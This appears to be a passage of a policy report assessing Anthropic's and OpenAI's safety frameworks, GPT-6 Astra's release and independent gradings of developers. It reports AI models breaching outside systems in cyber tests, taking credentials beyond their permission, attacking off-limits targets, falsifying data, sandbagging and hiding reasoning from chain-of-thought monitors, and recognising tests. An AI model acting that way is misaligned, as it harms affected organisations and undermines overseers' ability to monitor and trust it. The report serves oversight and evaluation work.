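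Anthropic claims that current models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to plan and act harmfully without leaving traces. As evidence, it cites tests in which the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving important things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising what they did. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Anthropic argues that this only partly undermines its tests, while thezvi thinks it could undermine them a great deal in the cases that matter. Outsiders could run similar tests on the public models, but not on Model 2.

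Anthropic concludes that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that unknown, widespread misalignment is very unlikely, because the company would probably have noticed it. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular situations. On that point, thezvi found that Anthropic offered little support beyond its general experience with its models.

On safeguards, Anthropic argues that a model attempting something catastrophic would have to think about it repeatedly, and that monitoring would probably catch it doing so at least once. Outsiders have almost no way to check this, since it depends on how well Anthropic monitors its own systems. The available record is discouraging, because Anthropic noticed its models' breaches of real organisations during cyber tests only when it reviewed its logs later.

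These steps led Anthropic to rate the risk "very low", but it published a rating of "low". It attributed the difference to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber tests. In other words, the company did not fully trust its own argument. The decision was contested inside Anthropic and was probably right, but it makes the rating harder to assess, because a reader who checks every step still arrives at "very low" and has to accept the last adjustment as a matter of judgement.

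Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reported that the 24-minute review found the section on misalignment largely faithful but objected that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. The review also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but did not address them in more detail before publication. A Claude model's independence is questionable when the report is about whether Claude models can be trusted, but this reviewer had seen evidence that no outside reader has.

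### An eleven-month gap in the filters

The August report also corrects the February one. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often without screening that could have stopped even an attacker with modest skills. A setting meant for internal use had disabled the blocking and the logging, so nobody at Anthropic received a warning.

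After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 were neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That seems plausible, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts, which only Anthropic can check.

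In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. It now says the risk at the time was "low". The February report passed through Anthropic's reviewers and its chief executive with this omission. Someone had to check whether the filters were running to discover that they were off, because careful reasoning about them could not have revealed it. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are other such problems it does not know about.

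### The ratings for Claude Opus 5.5

Risk reports cover many models, so Anthropic usually gives its verdict on a single new model in that model's system card. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and rated misalignment risk "low".

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use *known* chemical or biological weapons. Declaring that a model has reached CB-1 is the cautious verdict, and an assessor then has to judge whether the resulting protections work. These include the filters, limits on who can get exemptions from them, and measures against theft of the model. Anthropic first activated these protections in May 2025, the month the contractor gap began.

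Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, which concerns *novel* weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The group MCNAIR examined the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had assessed three weeks earlier. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says that Anthropic relied mostly on sessions in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model failed to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or technical advice with the right degree of confidence. Such sessions may well be more realistic than an automated test, but another laboratory cannot rerun them and compare scores. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May.

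The wording of the threshold also affects whether a model crosses it. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" capable attackers to build such weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic changed this so that the model must be able to substitute for scarce human expertise, and said the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about. Its August report found that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They might have met version 3.0's February wording. This would have had limited practical effect, since crossing CB-2 under version 3.0 mainly meant extending existing protections to more uses and advising policymakers. Still, an assessor who reads "CB-2 not reached" should check the date of the definition used.

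Anthropic carries misalignment ratings over from one document to the next. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk, and Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same in February 2026. In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as higher than before but still "very low", even though earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, actively concealed what they were doing. In the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic based its argument on the "very low" rating of Fable 5, a more capable model. By 1 September, it had raised the rating to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing the reasons given in the August report.

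If the Opus 5.5 rating is also based on those reasons, it reflects Anthropic's reduced confidence in its methods more than anything specific to the model. The RSP does not define "low" or "very low", so readers cannot tell how large the change was.

### What an assessor could conclude

Anthropic gives anyone assessing adequacy a good deal to work with, because it names the threats, argues from evidence to a conclusion, admits weak points and identifies who accepted the remaining risk. Under the RSP, Anthropic judges whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but the policy sets no risk rating above which the company must hold a model back, outside the two situations involving competitors. The change in rating from "very low" to "low" therefore had no automatic consequence. The RSP also doesn't require Anthropic to judge each year whether the framework itself is still adequate, as the Code's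 framework assessment does.

Adherence is easier to assess in principle, because version 3.0 requires a third party to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The first review would be due around February 2027, and the policy does not require Anthropic to publish it. The reviewer will need to track which version applied when, since Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months.

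So far, the public record of non-adherence comes mostly from Anthropic. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that during the first year of the RSP:

- it had completed a round of tests three days late;
- it had replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the rules required;
- some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities;
- tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

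Anthropic judged that these shortfalls all posed minimal risk, which is believable. It responded in part by loosening its rules, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. That may have been sensible, but a company that loosens a rule after failing to meet it will look more compliant the next year without changing its practices.

The August 2026 disclosures are more serious. Besides the filter gap, thezvi's account of the report lists training that put pressure on models' written reasoning, training on misaligned behaviour in a production run, and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Pressure on written reasoning is a problem for the misalignment argument because it can teach a model to hide the evidence that monitors look for. These are safeguard failures, but it is less clear that they broke the RSP, which barely covers training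 methods. The filter gap comes closer to a breach. The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, but it is hard to see how 50,000 contractors with patchy vetting qualified. Anthropic followed its rule on disclosing such departures, which lets it wait for the next risk report, so the public learned of the gap about four months after it closed.

At least one allegation of a breach came from outside Anthropic. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* alleges that the company failed to publish an analysis of that model's risks when the RSP required it. The dispute is over whether Anthropic deployed the model publicly when it gave launch partners access, or only when it later released the model to some 40 more organisations. Anthropic had not defined public deployment, so the critic's reading is reasonable but not the only one possible.

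## OpenAI's safeguards decision for GPT-6 Astra

As written, OpenAI's framework is stricter than Anthropic's because it forbids releasing a model with certain capabilities until its safeguards are good enough. In August and September 2026, OpenAI applied that rule to GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had widely released and the first to reach the framework's top level.

### What the framework requires at Critical

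OpenAI published its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The framework tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. When OpenAI introduced the thresholds, it explained that a *High* capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while a *Critical* one could create new ones.

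In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as High if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
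- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. For a model with Critical capability, it requires such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. A model that can break into protected systems by itself could do harm from inside the company's own data centres. OpenAI had a warning of this risk in July, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber test, though Astra was not among them.

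The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, so the people who accept the remaining risk also run the company, as they do at Anthropic.

The standard they apply is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, objected that "sufficiently minimizing" the risk would be the right requirement at any level of danger, so the phrase doesn't specify how much assurance is enough at this level. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) went further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. OpenAI did delay Astra and strengthen its safeguards, but that doesn't refute their argument, which is about what the framework guarantees.

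OpenAI had promised not to release any model with more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 rewrite dropped this promise and let OpenAI release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's published case for Astra depends on the claim that the safeguards suffice and does not use that exception.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. The risk assessments in that document apply to released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around human oversight. The requirement to protect a Critical model throughout development therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's other, voluntary framework.

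### From "cannot rule out" to release

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent. Acting before it had proof was sensible, because tests can easily understate what a model can do.

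But a rule about development only takes effect once someone has measured the capability, and Astra may have been Critical for some time before anyone tested for it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and other model use involving tools. The monitoring had concentrated on the work OpenAI considered riskiest. OpenAI may therefore have been running a Critical model without the safeguards its framework requires, for a period that outsiders cannot determine.

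In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. Under its new monitoring system, automated detectors escalate suspicious activity, and the most serious alerts page staff. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. The pauses and the added expense suggest that the company took the threshold seriously, although OpenAI is the only source for the 20% figure.

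Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework it was applying, now that models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Outsiders learned of both judgements at once, two days before the launch and before OpenAI published the system card.

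The restrictions on the rollout were mostly about cybersecurity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme on 3 September and said paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

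### The case for release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives good grounds for the Critical rating. Experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, and were not allowed to offer it any ideas. Astra compromised the browser in 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained control of the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used that last result to justify the lower rating of High, but it chose the more cautious rating.

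The safeguards then had to cover the risk that someone could use Astra for an attack and the risk that Astra could carry one out without being asked.

The evidence on the first route is fairly strong. OpenAI combines trained refusals, automated filters, bans and restricted access. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a demonstration attack under the standard settings and 92% with Daybreak Blue, so the restrictions make a large difference. Four outside firms tried to bypass the safeguards and were told which layer had blocked them, but they found no bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new bypasses, which the company says it has mitigated. Much now depends on how well OpenAI vets Daybreak Blue users and whether attackers can take over their accounts.

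For the second route, OpenAI relied mainly on evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems planted in a very hard cyber test | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

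These are large improvements, and OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra cannot simply have learned to pass them. The third test is narrow, since OpenAI designed it after the Hugging Face breach and it involves only two planted systems. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to stress that a lack of observed failures does not show that Astra is reliable elsewhere. The remaining failures could also matter in practice. In one simulated task, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages without asking permission.

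Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test Astra for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could think. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

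### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, and OpenAI's monitors read this *chain of thought* for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, lists seven points about Astra's safety. The fifth is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

Part of the problem is that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to follow some rule in its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length samples, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI also told both models to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading the models' reasoning caught Sol nearly every time, but caught Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such underperformance.

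Other results are more reassuring. Monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack on the planted systems. Astra also failed to hide the long reasoning it needed for difficult maths problems, so a large, conspicuous attack would probably still trigger an alert. Subtle sabotage is a greater worry, because in some tests Astra avoided the top-priority alert that pages OpenAI's security team. Monitoring of customers' agents runs alongside their work, so an agent can do harm before the system stops it. In some developer interfaces, the system cannot pause an agent automatically.

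OpenAI responds that most of these results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that alignment is the main protection. This is only partly convincing, because in one test OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted systems and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed more of the attacks.

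The two parts of OpenAI's case also depend on each other. OpenAI used the chain of thought to judge misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks, so some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. The capability tests have a similar weakness, because OpenAI's ratings of below Critical for biology and below High for self-improvement are reliable only if Astra was trying to do well. Nothing in the card suggests that Astra underperformed without being instructed to, but such underperformance has become harder to detect. Anthropic, by contrast, based much of its August argument on tests in which its models were poor at hiding their reasoning.

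OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. It has not published the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, produced the strongest evidence against OpenAI's claims about alignment. It put Astra in simulated cyber tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects unrelated to its task, all of them simulated. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra made such attacks in 2 of 500 runs.

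OpenAI included these figures in the system card. On 28 September, AISI reported further results, which The Next Web covered in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, an early version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The card's figure for Astra is lower, at 60 in 499 (12%), which different test conditions may explain. The comparison with Sol matters more, because OpenAI's case for release depends heavily on Astra being better aligned than its predecessor, and in AISI's tests Astra completed the attack more than four times as often.

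Some of that difference may be due to skill, since Sol may have tried and failed to complete attacks in runs where Astra succeeded. Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, sometimes correctly. If it attacks only when it knows they are simulated, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real environments. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card, but pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going out of bounds.

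Clear instructions almost eliminated the behaviour, and OpenAI's filters might have blocked some of what remained, so AISI's results do not prove that the release was a mistake. But ordinary users seldom list everything an agent must not touch, so the results make it hard to treat the zeros in OpenAI's own tests as typical.

AISI also supported OpenAI's findings on monitoring. It put Astra's ability to solve maths problems without writing out any reasoning at 30.9 minutes on its difficulty scale, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI had limited time and did not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent. It made no claim about whether Astra actually evades monitors.

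### How far the judgement is documented

OpenAI says it wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. By OpenAI's account, it therefore assessed the adequacy of its safeguards in writing before release. The system card contains a public summary that includes much of what the fictional Larkfield's card lacked. In it, OpenAI gives thresholds, describes the routes to harm and admits to serious weaknesses.

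The public summary doesn't include the advisory group's recommendation, any disagreement within the group, or an estimate of the remaining risk. It also doesn't specify what test result would have stopped the launch. Most of the published figures compare Astra with Sol, but the framework requires OpenAI to minimise the risk sufficiently, and a new model can behave better than the old one without meeting that requirement. If Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol but could do ten times as much damage each time, it would be the more dangerous model. The Safeguards Report may address this, but readers of the public summary have to trust OpenAI's judgment that the risk is sufficiently minimised.

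### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's internal assessments can also lead it not to release a model. It had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

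OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of a test result, despite strong commercial reasons to go ahead. This is better evidence that its assessments influence its decisions than anything it published about Astra. If a company always concludes that its safeguards are sufficient, outsiders have little reason to believe its tests matter.

However, this assessment is less open to scrutiny than the one for Astra, because the public knows of it mainly through the press. It is unclear whether the advisory group recommended the decision, or whether the model failed a threshold that OpenAI had set beforehand. The first Astra also exceeded its scope in some of AISI's tests, but OpenAI still released it. A much higher failure rate in GPT-6.1, for example, could justify treating the two models differently, but outsiders can't check this unless OpenAI publishes its criterion.

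### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI also proposed requiring a *safety case* before a frontier training run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that AI developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop and deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

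A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it down into smaller claims that evidence can support. Suppose OpenAI wants to train a model like Astra for another two weeks. The main claim might be that doing so will not lead to severe harm, for three reasons:

1. The model cannot reach outside systems from its training environment.
2. If it did get out, staff would notice and stop it before it caused serious damage.
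3. It is unlikely to try.

Attempts by security experts to break out of the environment could support the first claim, timed drills the second, and alignment tests the third. A reviewer could then challenge each claim separately. AISI's results count against the third, and the decline in monitorability counts against the second. The author would have to answer both objections or accept that the case is weaker than it looked.

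In a safety case, every result has to support or weaken a particular claim, and a missing piece of evidence leaves a visible gap. A system card reports test results by topic instead, so Astra's card can present encouraging alignment results and discouraging monitoring results in separate chapters without working out what they imply together. The internal Safeguards Report may already come close to a safety case, though it concerned Astra's launch.

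The timing would be the larger change. OpenAI's proposal would restore something like the mid-training assessment that the EU Code's drafters dropped, at a stage when stopping is easier and no customers are waiting. It would also fit the Critical threshold, which already requires sufficient safeguards during development.

A safety case for continuing a training run would need regular renewal, because the model changes as it trains and evidence from the first week may be out of date by the third. A company that wants to continue a run can also usually find an argument for doing so. A safety case is most useful when its reviewer did not write it, can see the evidence and has the authority to reject the case. Under OpenAI's current framework, the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and the executives who want the model make the final decision.

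## What independent gradings of developers' safety frameworks show

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about their safeguards than most of their competitors, so their documents are a poor guide to the rest of the industry. Two nonprofits have compared developers systematically. The Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade companies on a wide range of safety practices, while SaferAI scores only the text of their safety frameworks. Both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest but give no company a good mark.

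### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. For each one, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the domains they knew best, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, using the US scale on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

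Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C. Meta received a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

These overall grades are a weak guide to whether safeguards are adequate, because they also cover matters such as user privacy, whistleblowing and military contracts. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. A company with excellent safeguards could still decline to sign it. The domain on safety frameworks is more relevant because it covers how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable limits on them, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible.

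Changes in the letter grades can also mislead. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C, but its score fell only to 2.28, from 2.31 in the previous winter's edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The scores of xAI (from 1.17 to 0.65) and DeepSeek (from 1.02 to 0.47) fell further. Even these declines call for some caution, since the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer, and xAI had stopped answering the survey.

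Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, although the company had dropped its pledge to pause in that time. One reviewer thought dropping the pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and the single grade reflects both how much a policy specifies and how firmly it binds the company. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

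### Scoring the text of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after promising to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The SaferAI team used 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100%. A firm commitment earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

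Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework, as the paper discloses. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%.

The scale is deliberately demanding because its criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation that have managed serious risks for decades. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it does a third of what safety requires. The scores are more useful for comparing companies. Most developers could improve a lot by borrowing from each other's frameworks. A company that adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

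Under the criteria closest to an adequacy assessment, a company must state how much risk it will accept, in both probability and severity. It must then set a measurable level of capability or risk that triggers stronger safeguards, and a measurable standard for those safeguards. Finally, it must explain why meeting that standard keeps the remaining risk within the stated limit.

None of the 12 companies completed this argument:

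- No company combined probability and severity in its limit. OpenAI put rough numbers on severity, counting harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not specify what probability of such harm it would accept.
- Eight companies scored 10% or less on numerical triggers. Many relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining them.
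- No company scored above 10% on numerical standards for safeguards against misuse. One example would be a rule that a model must refuse more than 99% of dangerous requests. The fictional Larkfield's model, which refused 98.6%, would have failed that rule, and any reader of its system card could have seen this.
- No company scored above 50% on explaining why its safeguards would keep risk within its limit. Google DeepMind came closest, by giving reasons why models with certain capabilities need certain levels of protection against theft.

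A company could still judge a particular model soundly without any of this in its framework, but it would set its standard only when making the decision.

The two gradings are not fully independent of each other. The institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, although its own panel did the grading. The gradings' agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI lead is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from two separate investigations. Stelling and colleagues' grading is easier to check because they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

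### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the companies without frameworks

The table compares the nine companies in the institute's index. The audit scores, from Stelling and colleagues, measure commitments to outside audit and review. The grades are the institute's marks for safety frameworks.

| Company | Published framework by June 2026 | Outside audit score, 2025 | Framework grade, winter 2025 | Framework grade, summer 2026 |
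|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 75% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 50% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 10% | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | 10% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Yes | 10% | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | No | Not scored | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not scored | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | Not scored | F | F |
| Mistral | No | Not scored | Not graded | F |

All five published frameworks provide for their own revision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the frameworks of the same 12 companies without scoring them, found an update policy in every one. However, METR counts stated intentions. An earlier edition (METR, 2025) defined this element as an intention to update the policy periodically, with a protocol for doing so. A company can meet that definition without writing down whether its current framework is good enough.

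The two methods can give very different impressions of the same documents. METR found provisions on how often to test models in nine frameworks, while Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 companies at 10% or less for committing to a regular testing schedule. Unless the frameworks changed between the two comparisons, at least four companies are in both groups.

Google DeepMind's framework covers more kinds of risk than most, and the company has extended it to manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of its models. But the Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives, and it found no internal or external audit mechanism. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Google DeepMind also declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment, because it considered its thresholds for that risk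 exploratory. Without such criteria, nobody could use the framework to judge whether misalignment risk was acceptable. The EU Code requires signatories, including Google, to have criteria for the related risk of losing control of a model. Google may have set them in a document that only the AI Office receives.

Meta is strongest at describing what could go wrong. Its framework links each catastrophic outcome to a scenario and to the capabilities that would make it possible, and it earned the highest score for stating in words what harm the company wants to prevent. But Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. If a rival's model already enabled the same attack, Meta's own model might not meet that condition, however dangerous it was. Meta has since published a fuller framework, and the institute's grade rose from D+ to C-. Reviewers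 still objected that the thresholds were undisclosed and that the framework didn't specify what power the board had over releases.

xAI's framework is the most lopsided. It sets out five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues considered the best published example of its kind. Yet xAI scored 5% on reducing risks, the lowest of the 12, and 0% on protecting its models from theft, because it stated only that it had "appropriate" security standards. The institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting its thresholds to release decisions. A reader can therefore learn how xAI thinks a disaster might happen, but not what the company would have to do about it.

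xAI also provides the clearest dated case of missing documentation. In July 2025, it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's evaluations, although it had committed in its framework to share those results. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests, and the final version, published that August, no longer included them. The AI Act's duties did not yet apply in July, so releasing Grok 4 without a card broke only xAI's own commitment.

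Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so by June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which also have no published framework, made no such promise. Alibaba's D- reflects some credit that reviewers gave it and Z.ai for having dedicated safety teams, not a weak framework.

According to the Future of Life Institute, binding Chinese rules require security assessments before deployment, and developers use official technical standards to carry them out. The institute suggests that the scarcity of voluntary commitments in China may partly reflect this different relationship with regulators. But it found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses the risks specific to frontier AI or defines how to assess them. A developer could therefore comply with Chinese law without assessing whether its model might help someone build a biological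 weapon. Reviewers did credit Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing risks from internal use.

Outsiders still have little chance to read a review of a framework's adequacy. Anthropic's risk reports come closest, but they assess the risks from its models, not the framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no audit mechanisms that would produce a report to publish. As signatories of the Code's safety chapter, Google and xAI must assess their frameworks every year, but they need not publish the results. Meta did not sign, so it has not promised to write such an assessment.

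### Outside assurance and incident reporting

The gradings are most consistently negative about outside assurance. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Companies do bring in outside testers, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay theirs, which limits the testers' independence. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it acknowledged that the testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use. The disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour, but such testing comes too late to inform the decision to start using the model internally.

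The audit scores in the table combine checks on whether developers follow their frameworks with checks on whether their safeguards are adequate. Anthropic scored 75%, mainly for committing to roughly annual outside reviews of procedural compliance, which would not cover whether its safeguards work. OpenAI scored 50% for outside checks of its security controls and stress tests of its safeguards, which bear more directly on adequacy, but it did not commit to an audit of whether it follows its framework. A reader who wants to know whether safeguards suffice might prefer OpenAI's commitment, despite the lower score. G42 scored 90%, the highest of the 12, for promising annual compliance audits and seeking expert advice on its safeguards.

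Internal audit is rarer still. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on it, including OpenAI and Meta, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. All 12 also scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so a company can commission a thorough test and still control what the public learns from it.

Neither grading can show which developers report incidents properly. The institute has an indicator for reporting serious incidents to governments, but the experts graded whole domains, and this indicator is one of ten in a domain that also covers lobbying and the publication of *system prompts* (the standing instructions a company gives its model). Anthropic's B+ and OpenAI's B- therefore do not show which company is better at reporting incidents.

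Stelling and colleagues scored plans for responding to incidents, which concern readiness more than reporting. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because it commits to regular safety drills, while Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10% or less. They also examined promises to warn governments about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had committed to notify an authority when a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard. Google DeepMind only "aimed" to inform governments when a model posed a material risk to public safety, and OpenAI made no promise to alert anyone when a model reached the Critical level. Such warnings could be valuable, but they concern what a model can do, so a company could issue all of them and still fail to report an actual intrusion.

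### Do public documents understate private practice?

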